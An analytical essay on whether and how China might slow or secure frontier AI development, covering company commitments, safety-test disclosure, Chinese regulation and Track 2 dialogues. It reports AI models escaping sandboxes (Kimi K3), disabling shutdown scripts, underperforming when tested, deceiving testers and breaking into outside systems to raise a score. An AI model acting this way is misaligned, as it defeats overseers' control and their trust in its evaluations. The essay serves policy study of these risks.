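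How much the United States would lose by slowing down also depends on the size of its lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American computing power at about ten times China's and growing faster. On that view, safety measures that slow American companies a little would leave them well ahead. But the American advantage in computing power has not produced a comparable advantage in models, if the best ones are only 2.7 per cent apart. Amodei hoped that a slowdown might give safety researchers an extra year or two. A lead of a few months is too short for that, so he wants either chip controls to lengthen the lead or China to join the slowdown, but the controls make it harder to get China to join.

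One American company, Anthropic, has tried a shorter delay. It moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, at least six weeks later. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted the time to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if the work is unfinished in January. Smaller research projects continued. Altman also said that OpenAI had slowed its internal development, at a real competitive disadvantage.

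In September, Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told the Global Times that no company would actually slow down and that each only wanted the others to. That was true of Anthropic at the time, according to the Wall Street Journal, but no longer true by the end of November. Two companies accepted some delay without any promise from China, so the claim that American developers cannot slow down until China does is false for delays of this size. Six weeks is too short to show what would happen over a year. The race argument is a poor objection to delays of weeks, but it remains a serious objection to a long slowdown by the United States alone, which could use up the whole American lead.

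## Persuading companies or persuading the Party-state

Outsiders who want China to build AI more slowly or more safely can try to persuade its companies, the officials who regulate those companies, or the scientists who advise the officials. Each group's actions are a better guide to whom to persuade than executives' statements or silence. Chinese companies have made some serious promises but published little that outsiders can check. The Party-state has described the danger in strong terms, but most of its binding rules deal with other problems.

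### What the companies promised

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. Zhipu was the only Chinese one. The signatories promised to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They also promised to publish their plans for doing this before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

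Zhipu had therefore promised to stop in some circumstances, which is probably as close as any Chinese AI company has come to pledging a slowdown. The document explicitly mentioned severe risks, but there is no sign that Beijing punished Zhipu for signing it, so whatever keeps executives quiet does not prevent a company from signing such a text. The signature didn't earn Zhipu much goodwill in Washington either. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put the company on its export blacklist for allegedly helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu had still not published its plan when the Paris summit opened the next month.

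In December 2024 sixteen Chinese companies announced domestic safety commitments, more than the number of Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) found the two sets of commitments substantially similar. Under the constraint reading, we would expect this difference in signatories, because a Chinese document is politically safer to sign than a foreign one. But some of the companies may have paid no attention to Seoul.

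### What outsiders can check

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine Chinese companies (the seven leading companies plus MiniMax and StepFun) released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found results for 31 models, or 3.6 per cent, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results available by launch day, when they would have been most useful to people deciding whether to use the model.

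This figure depends on the firm's method. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) ("Disclosure gap in AI safety testing in China") explains that the researchers read model cards, release notes and technical reports. They looked for a number or a substantive finding about harmful output, evasion of safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities, and did not count general statements that a company had tested its model. They also did not apply a main model's result to its other versions, so a company that published tests of its flagship and then released ten variants without them would be counted as disclosing results for one model in eleven.

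The 3.6 per cent therefore probably understates how often companies publish tests of their most important models. It is also a weak measure of testing for catastrophic risk, because a privacy test counts as much as a test for dangerous capabilities. SemiAnalysis itself warned that a company may have run tests without publishing the results. DeepSeek, for example, says it evaluates safety, attacks its own models to find weaknesses and is developing internal systems to manage risk, but outsiders cannot verify these claims without results for particular models.

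The latest independent grading, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Zhipu, along with six Western companies. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, published it in July to put reputational pressure on companies. Seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They relied mostly on public material, supplemented by a questionnaire.

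No company scored above a C+ on the institute's scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that DeepSeek received an F, as did the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu scored below the top three but avoided an F.

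The three companies that received an F, and Alibaba, were the four that did not answer the questionnaire. Their low marks may partly reflect an unwillingness to be examined, which is a fault, but a different one from building dangerous models. DeepSeek's grade is also not evidence of a specifically Chinese problem, because an American and a French company did as badly. Reviewers found the whole industry weakest on existential safety, the category closest to catastrophic risk.

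Zhipu did answer the questionnaire. It depends heavily on government customers, yet it has cooperated with foreign safety initiatives more than DeepSeek has. One company is not conclusive evidence, but dependence on the state evidently does not have to stop a company from discussing safety with foreigners.

Outsiders can run some checks on open-weight models without the developer's cooperation. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that in August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox, a closed test environment, at the UK AI Security Institute. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat such a test on a model they have downloaded. Models that a company keeps for its own use are harder to examine.

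### Which rules bind

China's main binding rules on chatbots and similar products are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which date from July 2023 and apply to companies that offer these services to the public in mainland China. Depending on the service, a company may have to pass a security assessment and register before launch. After launch, it must control content and protect users.

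The measures also cover some of what happens during training. Poe Zhao, an analyst who writes about Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that they give providers duties in handling and annotating training data, and allow regulators to inspect the data and the algorithms. But these duties apply to companies that offer a service to the public. A developer that trained a powerful model and used it only in its own laboratory might have none of them, and recursive self-improvement would probably begin in such a laboratory.

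Zhao pointed out another gap, which is that publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public, although it gives up more control than running a chatbot does. Regulators can order a company to switch off its chatbot, but neither they nor the company can recall copies of the weights already downloaded.

The Party-state's most explicit account of the dangers is in *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. The framework appeared two days after Amodei's September essay. Research institutes and companies helped draft it, according to Xinhua's official notice of the release, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

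The framework warns that a model pursuing a goal may take system privileges and outside resources without permission, deceive the people testing it, hide its abilities or refuse its users' instructions. It cites reports of models disabling a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately performing worse after noticing they were being tested, and breaking out of isolation into real outside systems to improve a test score. The framework also calls for work on shared norms for catastrophic AI risks and for AI to remain under human control at all times.

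It also calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority", and lists other countries' export controls among the safety risks because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. A Chinese official could therefore cite it to support stricter testing, faster development, or a complaint about American trade policy.

The framework is guidance that asks developers to check safety during training, but Zhao noted that it gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to observe that training. Anthropic adopted such access for its own training in September. Chinese regulators can demand information from companies, while Anthropic's evaluators cannot demand it from Anthropic's competitors. However, no outsider has a continuing role inside a Chinese laboratory.

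Guidance can still turn into obligations. 박, in the Korean site OhmyNews, describes how the framework feeds into national standards, then industry rules, and finally company practice. The process is furthest along for agents. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The Standard reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. If the final standard required tests for deception and escape, it would be much better evidence of official concern than the framework.

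A national AI law could fill some of these gaps by covering the release of weights or models that a company uses only internally. China planned such a law but delayed it in the years after ChatGPT's release, when it was trying to catch up with the United States. According to Singer and Sheehan, the government instead changed its existing rules gradually. Delaying the law for the sake of growth suggests that officials did not consider the gaps urgent at the time, but it is weaker evidence of their views now that Chinese models are much more capable.

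### Agencies that want different things

The Interim Measures became weaker as they moved through the government. The Cyberspace Administration's draft of April 2023 required training data and outputs to be true, accurate, objective and diverse, a standard no developer could have met. Chinese scholars held meetings and published suggested changes, while Baidu lobbied quietly for similar ones. The final version adopted many of these changes.

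The final version also listed the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning body, as its second signatory, after the Cyberspace Administration and ahead of five other agencies. The order matters because it helps to determine budgets and careers in the Chinese bureaucracy. The Cyberspace Administration, which had gained power by controlling the internet, now had to share AI policy with a commission that wanted economic growth.

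Other agencies have different concerns. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could threaten China's critical infrastructure. An official with that fear could reasonably want China to build equally powerful models for its own defence. The Foreign Ministry wants the United Nations to play the leading role in governing AI. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 15 September that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

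These differences make it misleading to speak of persuading "China". A report on how AI agents escape from test environments might interest the Cyberspace Administration, where a senior official, Wang Lihong, called for vigilance about such escapes on 1 September. The planning commission would want to know what a safeguard costs. The state security ministry might care most about who else could see the results.

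China's strict AI regulation is poor evidence that any of these agencies fears catastrophe. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) argues that the rules are generally aimed at political and social risks, such as deepfakes of leaders, forbidden answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, and emotional dependence on chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration's specialist teams audit how reliably models handle politically sensitive questions. A model could pass all of these audits and still deceive its evaluators or help someone make a biological weapon.

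The regulator registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 the year before. Singer and Sheehan interpret the faster approvals as a sign that officials had become more confident they could control models' output. They also suggest that officials may see an unacceptable chatbot answer as less dangerous than a viral post, because only one user reads it. If so, officials could relax the rules further while the risk of losing control of AI increased.

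But the system built for censorship would also be useful for testing AI for dangerous capabilities. Officials already have a register of AI services, powers to inspect them and several years of experience with the companies, so they could add these tests sooner than a government starting from nothing. China would still need people who know how to run the tests, and a political decision to require them.

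### Money, staff and chips

The state can influence the pace of AI development without a new safety law. Venture capital investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the first quarter of 2025 from a year earlier, which made state support more valuable. After DeepSeek's success that January, provincial officials in Zhejiang reportedly began screening investors before they met the company's leaders. They also told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff, some of whom had to hand in their passports because they knew things that could count as state secrets.

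The government has also intervened over computing power. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration reportedly told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The aim was to reduce dependence on American suppliers, even though Chinese companies were already short of computing power. Beijing will evidently accept some delay to its leading AI companies for a goal it considers important, but it is not known to have limited their chips or funding because their models had become too dangerous.

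This weakens the claim that the Party-state could never impose a slowdown, but supports the view that it has not yet wanted one. It also gives outsiders a reason to be careful about wanting the Party-state to intervene, because a Party-state that took over AI development in the name of safety might concentrate computing power in a secret national project. Such a project would be harder to inspect than several companies that publish their weights.

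### The scientists who advise the state

Some Chinese scientists have influenced official thinking about catastrophic risk without running a company or a ministry. The best-documented case is the founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs from dozens of interviews.

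A few Chinese scientists had worried about severe AI risks since the late 2010s. In 2021 the science ministry published ethical norms calling for AI always to remain under human control, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua chaired the body responsible for them. By 2023 Chinese scientists were signing international statements about extinction and attending meetings abroad, and in November that year China joined the AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British and American governments announced their AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, at the summit. Several of the Chinese scientists then wanted an institute of their own.

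The Chinese scientists who wanted an AI safety institute got their opportunity in 2024. In June, Chinese speakers at a Beijing conference responded enthusiastically when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea. The next month, Party leaders at a meeting called for a system to supervise AI safety. They did not specify the risks or mention an institute, but the scientists could now present their proposal as a way of carrying out Party policy. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up organisations that they hoped would become the national institute. In September, Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations that named a Chinese network.

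CnAISDA finally appeared in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris summit. It is a coalition that includes Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research bodies under the industry ministry, so the government avoided choosing a winner among the rival groups. Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and former vice foreign minister Fu Ying helped build it. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

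Their achievement was limited. When Singer and colleagues studied CnAISDA in mid-2025, its main job was to represent China abroad. Unlike its British and American counterparts, it did not appear set up to test models itself, although several of its members did so separately. Its leaders credibly claimed official support, but its exact relationship to the government was unclear. Singer and colleagues suggest that the Party probably supported it more because it wanted a role in global AI governance than because it was deeply concerned about AI safety.

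The scientists succeeded partly because each step suited the government for other reasons. An institute gave China a seat at meetings that the British and Americans had started, and it imposed no costs on Chinese companies. The scientists would find it harder to persuade officials to restrict training, which would slow growth and annoy the economic planners. Their access is still valuable. Few foreigners could warn a Chinese audience about AI with authority comparable to Yao's. He has received a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping, and he told a 2024 conference in Shanghai that people would be eliminated if they did nothing about AI.

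The scientists also have links to the companies. Yao runs a well-known computer science programme whose graduates have gone on to some of China's leading AI start-ups, and Zhipu came out of Tsinghua. A professor there can raise a danger with both officials and the engineers who would have to fix it, without appearing to speak for a foreign government.

Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, reports that some influential members of China's AI policy community have expressed growing concern in conversation about the risks of the most advanced models, and interest in limiting the pace of development as one response. The wider community still doubted Amodei's motives or whether his plan would work. These private views are more encouraging for advocates of a slowdown than the official replies in September, but they come from advisers, who do not make the decisions.

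### If executives are constrained

Under the constraint reading, a worried executive needs official permission, or at least official language he can borrow. TC260's framework now provides some of that language. He could announce that his company tests its models for deception and cite a Chinese standards body as the reason, without mentioning extinction or Anthropic. Outsiders who want companies to take such steps may therefore do more good by helping Chinese experts improve the framework than by asking executives to sign foreign statements.

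Official approval may also matter more than it used to. Chinese companies once had fairly wide latitude to set their own policies on advanced AI safety. Singer and Sheehan thought that the Party's closer attention after DeepSeek's success could make companies more hesitant to depart from its unspoken norms. If they are right, a company might avoid safeguards stricter than its competitors' because adopting them would imply that official rules were too weak.

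Foreign pressure on companies could easily backfire. In June and July 2026, Sam Altman, Anthropic's executives and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies said that safety might require slower development. Zhuang found that Chinese media reported this but the government issued no statement. Officials attacked the idea in September, after Amodei combined it with criticism of the Communist Party and a request for tighter chip controls. After that, a Chinese executive who supported a slowdown would have seemed to side with the Party's critics.

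The comparison is suggestive, although Amodei's essay was also more prominent than the summer statements and came shortly before the presidential summit. Still, it is reasonable to expect the Party to answer an attack on itself before it considers a technical proposal in the same document. Advocates who want Beijing to consider their technical proposals should keep them separate from criticism of the Party, even if they believe both.

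Outsiders should not use censorship to excuse everything a Chinese AI company fails to do. Chinese companies have published safety results for 31 models, and no penalty for doing so is publicly known. A company that publishes nothing about its newest model can't plausibly blame censorship alone.

### If executives are unconcerned

The best way to persuade unconcerned executives depends on why they are unconcerned. Chan says that Chinese companies work on recursive self-improvement but believe it will not take off for a long time, because they have less computing power and progress has been slower. They may see American warnings about an imminent explosion as accurate for Anthropic but irrelevant to themselves. Measurements of how much their own models already speed up their research would address this belief directly.

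Another belief is that someone else will solve the problem. Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute in Washington, says in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026) that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and think they can piggyback on American work on alignment and security. This is sensible if safeguards transfer easily from one company's models to another's. Researchers could test whether they do by applying published American methods to Chinese open-weight models and reporting where the methods fail.

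Kimi K3's escape from its test sandbox in August is useful evidence against both beliefs. It involved a Chinese model and an ability the model already had, so Moonshot's engineers could take it seriously without accepting any theory about superintelligence. A detailed account of what K3 did would be a better reply to the company's sceptical technicians than another open letter.

Officials also respond to such evidence. The framework describes a model that broke into real outside systems to improve its test score, which closely matches the July attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI and others disclosed within weeks. If that was the source, an American company's report reached an official Chinese document in about two months. Such reports are hard to dismiss as advertising because they damage the company that publishes them.

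Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told Thompson that Americans tend to fit each new development into a story about approaching AGI, whereas China's leaders assess new evidence without that conclusion in mind. On his account, they may still be open to evidence from incidents. But evidence that convinces them of a danger may not convince them to slow down. An official could respond to an incident report by asking for better sandboxes, for example. The framework accepts that AI may be accelerating beyond human control and still puts innovation first.

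### What companies can and cannot do

Companies alone cannot bring about a national slowdown under either reading. If outsiders had a 50 per cent chance of persuading each of the seven leading companies to accept a long pause, and each company decided independently, the chance that all seven would agree would be less than 1 per cent. Even with a 90 per cent chance for each company, it would be 48 per cent.

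If one company paused alone, its competitors would carry on, as the DeepSeek engineer Liu Shengyu argued, and China's AI development would hardly slow down. Each company would be more willing to stop if it knew that the rest would too. But someone would have to assure them of that, inspect their data centres and deal with newcomers, and in China only the Party-state can do this.

Smaller changes do not need such agreement. The table compares the levers by the change an outsider might want.

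| Change | Who could make it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety results before launch | Any company, for its own models | Cost, and the risk of bad publicity when competitors publish nothing |
| Withhold the weights of a dangerous model | Its developer | Open release attracts users, and existing rules may not cover it |
| Test for deception and escape during training | A company by choice, or regulators by requirement | Framework 3.0 only recommends such checks |
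| Give outside evaluators continuing access to a laboratory | A company, probably with official permission | Secrecy, and the lack of any legal right to access |
| Limit the pace of training nationwide | The Party-state's leaders | They give priority to growth and fear helping the United States |

The case for working with companies is strongest for the changes near the top of the table. Company engineers know how the models behave and can often fix a fault in days. They can also adopt foreign methods without waiting for a treaty, as one team of Chinese agent developers did with METR's. If a foreign researcher shows Alibaba how to stop Qwen from helping someone design a pathogen, that helps whether or not Beijing and Washington trust each other.

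Companies also help write the rules. Baidu lobbied for weaker Interim Measures in 2023, and companies took part in drafting the 2026 framework. An engineer who has seen his model deceive a tester may argue for a stricter standard at the next drafting meeting. Persuading companies can therefore indirectly persuade the state, although companies have an interest in resisting expensive requirements.

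Open weights are the most urgent reason to approach companies directly. A regulator may take years to require tests before release, and a treaty may take longer, but a company can publish a dangerous model's weights in an afternoon. For now the decision to release is largely the developer's, so an outsider with evidence that a Chinese model is dangerous should take it to the model's engineers first, and also to the regulator if they go ahead with the release.

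## What unofficial dialogues have achieved

Foreigners often use unofficial meetings to show Chinese engineers and officials evidence of danger from AI. Diplomats call such meetings Track 2 when the participants are scholars, scientists, company staff and former officials who do not speak for their governments, and Track 1.5 when serving officials also attend informally. Several of these meetings on AI have produced statements about catastrophic risk that go further than anything the Chinese and American governments have signed. There is much less evidence that they have led to a law, company policy or official agreement that would not otherwise exist.

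### How a private meeting can affect policy

The clearest recent example concerns US-China military talks, which China cut off in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. Sarah Beran, the top China official on the National Security Council at the time, recalls that the administration used Track 2 meetings to float ideas about how the talks might resume, at what level and on which topics. Officials then negotiated over the ideas through formal channels. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to restore the talks in 2023, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), an NPR report.

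An official who asks such questions formally may appear to be making a concession. An unofficial participant can raise them as his own ideas, and the other side's participants can take them home and report back. If the answer is discouraging, both governments can deny any involvement in the conversation. This works only if the participants still know and trust each other after official contact has stopped. Beran has reason to praise such dialogues because she is about to lead an organisation that runs them, but she is describing something she did as an official.

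Closed meetings also make it easier to be frank. Samm Sacks, an American expert on Chinese technology who joined several discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, said that people speak more candidly when they don't have to reach a public consensus. If she is right, public joint statements are probably less candid than the conversations behind them.

Another benefit is shared vocabulary. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security, so an American who proposes talks on "AI safety" may seem to be asking about censorship or national defence. Experts who notice the confusion can agree on a narrower definition, and those who also advise ministries or draft standards can use it in official texts.

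### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The main dialogue series on catastrophic risk is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four academics convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the series, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page on the research group FAR.AI's website. The table covers the first four meetings and draws on the signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

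| Meeting | Signatories from Chinese companies | What the signatories wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | None | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | The chief executives of Zhipu and RealAI, ByteDance's head of research, and the chairman of AsiaInfo | A ban on developing AI that crosses certain red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | Zhipu's chief scientist | Emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees from developers, and research on verification |
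| Shanghai, July 2025 | A co-founder of StepFun and the chief executive of RealAI | Compulsory safety evaluations, red lines that others can verify, and AI that is safe by design |

The Beijing meeting produced the most specific demands. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* counts 24 signatories and five red lines. The signatories wanted to prohibit AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or conduct cyberattacks.

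The signatories included Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu, one of the seven leading companies. He publicly supported a ban on certain kinds of AI development to prevent a catastrophe, which is the clearest exception to the silence of Chinese AI executives. Political cover is a better explanation than secrecy for why he felt able to sign, because the organisers published his name. The state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence co-hosted the meeting, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed the same statement.

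On the second day the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reports that the officials were enthusiastic. It does not report the chief executives' reaction, which would have been more useful for interpreting their silence.

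Two months later Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments. The Beijing meeting may have influenced that decision, or Zhipu may already have been more willing than its competitors to sign such documents. ByteDance's head of research had also signed in Beijing, but his company did not join at Seoul, so one senior signature was evidently not enough to get a company to join.

Zhipu's later conduct is another reason for caution. Its chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed the Venice statement, whose text appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The signatories wanted developers to show their national authorities that their systems would not cross red lines such as those from Beijing, one of which concerned AI that improves itself autonomously. Sixteen months later, at AGI-Next, Tang hoped for machines that set their own training tasks and reward functions. The two positions are compatible if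 people approve each step, but signing the statement doesn't seem to have made him warier of AI that improves itself.

Nobody from the seven leading companies signed the Shanghai statement. Executives may have become more cautious after DeepSeek's success brought closer attention from the Party, or the organisers may have invited different people. But no head of a leading American AI company signed any of the four statements either, although several of them often talk about catastrophe. Sam Bowman, a researcher, represented Anthropic in Venice and Shanghai. An executive's absence from these meetings is therefore poor evidence that he is unconcerned.

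The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, was mainly about misuse. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the signatories as scientists and governance experts. They expected criminals or terrorists with minimal skills to acquire some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and warned that biological misuse would soon follow. The English text in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Preventing AI-enabled attacks from causing large-scale harm to society") calls for legally binding thresholds at which developers would have to test a model and delay its release. The signatories also wanted developers of open-weight models to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data.

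The subject was a shrewd choice because a terrorist's cyberattack could harm both the United States and China, and both have reason to prevent one even if they distrust each other's intentions. Delaying a release also limits the spread of dangerous capabilities without requiring anyone to stop training.

### Tracing the statements into Chinese policy

The Shanghai signatories warned that AI systems already showed an ability and a tendency to undermine their creators' control. Fourteen months later, the safety framework from China's standards committee described models that deceive testers and resist shutdown. The resemblance suggests that the dialogue may have influenced the framework, but both groups could have read the same published experiments.

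Similar wording can also give the false impression that the dialogues influenced Chinese policy. IDAIS participants and Chinese officials both call for human control of AI, but the science ministry's norms did so in 2021, two years before the first IDAIS meeting. Xue Lan, who helped develop those norms, later signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. The dialogues may have taken the phrase from Chinese policy.

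There is better evidence that international contact helped Chinese scientists at home. Singer and colleagues found that this contact made AI safety a legitimate policy priority in China, though one ranked below growth, and contributed to the founding of CnAISDA. They also describe academics as a main channel for policy ideas in China. But IDAIS was only one of several contacts, so it accounts for at most part of the effect.

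### Brookings, Tsinghua and the digital economy

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and security since 2019. Fu Ying and John Allen, a retired Marine general who then headed Brookings, led the early rounds. Their groups discussed which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack and how to keep such weapons under human control. They later worked on a joint glossary. The known participants are mainly scholars, former officials and retired officers. No head of a leading Chinese AI company is known to have attended.

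Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who has taken part in Track 2 talks on military AI, told NPR that years of quiet dialogue made possible the November 2024 agreement to keep nuclear decisions under human control. Experts discussed the subject for years before the presidents did, which fits his account. But it is hard to know what the governments would have agreed without those talks, and a participant is not the best judge. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman draws on seven years in a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security to discuss shared concerns about cyber and biological risks, the same two subjects IDAIS chose in London.

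A separate dialogue on the digital economy held its eighth round in Beijing in October 2025. The American delegates included Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, along with business consultants and investors. Most of the Chinese delegates came from universities, institutes and industry associations. The two delegations published their conclusions in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

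The two delegations jointly recommended that leading laboratories and safety experts hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control, shielded from pressures between the two governments. They also wanted the countries to agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres. They thought compatible testing methods were a more realistic near-term goal than uniform standards. There is no public sign yet that the leading laboratories have held the dialogue on loss of control. The delegates recognised the gap, since they recommended bringing AI companies into future meetings.

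Company staff did contribute to a scientific exchange in Singapore in May 2026. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes contributions from employees of Huawei, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Huawei makes AI chips and models but is not one of the seven companies. Endorsing a list of research priorities also requires little of the contributors' employers. Still, company researchers can compare methods in such a setting without committing their employers to anything.

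### The Pugwash precedent

The IDAIS signatories in Beijing compared their task with the scientific and governmental cooperation that helped prevent nuclear war. The best-known example is the Pugwash conferences. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. The conferences continued throughout the Cold War. In 1995 they shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the physicist Joseph Rotblat, one of their founders.

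Historians can trace one Pugwash idea to a head of government. In 1962 the American and Soviet governments could not agree on how to tell underground nuclear tests from earthquakes without sending inspectors into the Soviet Union. At a Pugwash meeting that September, scientists from both countries proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations. Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to John Kennedy in December. The two sides still disagreed about the number of inspections, and the 1963 test ban treaty did not cover underground tests.

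The effect of unofficial dialogue on missile defence is more contested. From 1964, American scientists told Soviet colleagues that missile defences would encourage each side to build more missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected this argument in 1967, but in 1972 his government signed a treaty that strictly limited such defences. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist, gives the scientists considerable credit in his 1999 book *Unarmed Forces*. Sceptics point out that the defences were expensive and unreliable, that the United States was building its own, and that American officials had made the same argument directly.

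Scholars also disagree about how independently the Soviet delegates could act, since the authorities chose and supervised them. In 1961 a US Senate subcommittee portrayed the conferences as an instrument of Soviet propaganda. But close supervision had an advantage, because the delegates had access to policymakers.

The precedent supports modest hopes for AI. Scientists can supply a government with an idea it later adopts, particularly if it has other reasons to do so. But the missile defence argument took eight years to lead to a treaty, and Amodei feared a disaster within a year. The Soviet state also owned all the weapons it was negotiating about, whereas companies hold much of the knowledge about advanced AI, and their staff have mostly been missing from the dialogues.

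### What executives might reveal in a closed room

If executives are constrained, a closed meeting could reveal concern they can't express in public, but its value depends on how far they trust the other participants. Suppose an executive has a one-in-three chance of being worried, as estimated earlier from leaks and interviews. In a meeting they trust, perhaps 60 per cent of worried executives would say so, while 10 per cent of unworried ones would profess concern out of politeness. An executive who voiced concern would then have a 75 per cent chance of being worried, compared with 18 per cent for one who didn't.

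If executives expect a leak and only 15 per cent of the worried ones speak up, the meeting would teach its organisers very little. Hearing an executive voice worry would raise the chance that he was worried from 33 to just 43 per cent, and hearing nothing would lower it to 32. Politeness can also make a meeting less informative. If 40 per cent of unworried executives voiced worry to humour their guests in an otherwise trusted meeting, an expression of worry would again mean only a 43 per cent chance of real concern.

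The leak of DeepSeek's investor meeting gave Chinese executives good reason to distrust private meetings. The state may also learn what is said in them. Two employees of a research academy under China's industry ministry signed the Shanghai statement, and an executive at the Shanghai meeting might reasonably have assumed that his words would reach the ministry. Executives may reveal more over dinner, with nobody else from China at the table, than in the formal sessions.

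Remarks that sound frank also need checking. At Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026, the leaders of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to stop releasing open-weight models. Yet Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) cites public reporting that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced Chinese models. The leaders may not have known about this, they may have given the safest answer, or the reporting may have been wrong. A foreign visitor could not have told which from the conversation alone.

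If executives are unconcerned, a dialogue can only inform or persuade them, and they have little reason to come. A chief executive who thinks extinction is a distant fantasy will not spend two days discussing it, but he might send his head of security to a meeting on how criminals could misuse his company's models. Organisers who want company staff to attend may therefore do better with the subjects of the London meeting than those of the Beijing meeting. Some of this work does not need a conference. Brian Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that his organisation, Concordia AI, works directly with leading laboratories on their safety frameworks.

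In both cases, the people expressing concern were mostly scientists. Only four of the 24 Beijing signatories came from Chinese companies, and the academics attended largely because they were already worried. These statements are good evidence that eminent and well-connected people in China take catastrophic risk seriously, but weak evidence that the heads of Alibaba or Tencent do, just as Bengio's warnings would be weak evidence of what Mark Zuckerberg thinks.

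### Chosen delegates, no authority, and spying

The state may choose the Chinese participants or tell them what to say. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, a delegate to the digital economy dialogue, published an article in China Daily in August 2026 that follows the official line on American export controls, the United Nations and developing countries. The article, reproduced by Tsinghua CISS as *Beyond the AI race* (2026), also lists loss of control among the risks of advanced AI and calls for Chinese-American talks on risk evaluation and crisis communication. This shows anyone planning a dialogue's agenda that a well-placed scholar can raise these risks in a state newspaper, although outsiders cannot tell from it how worried she is.

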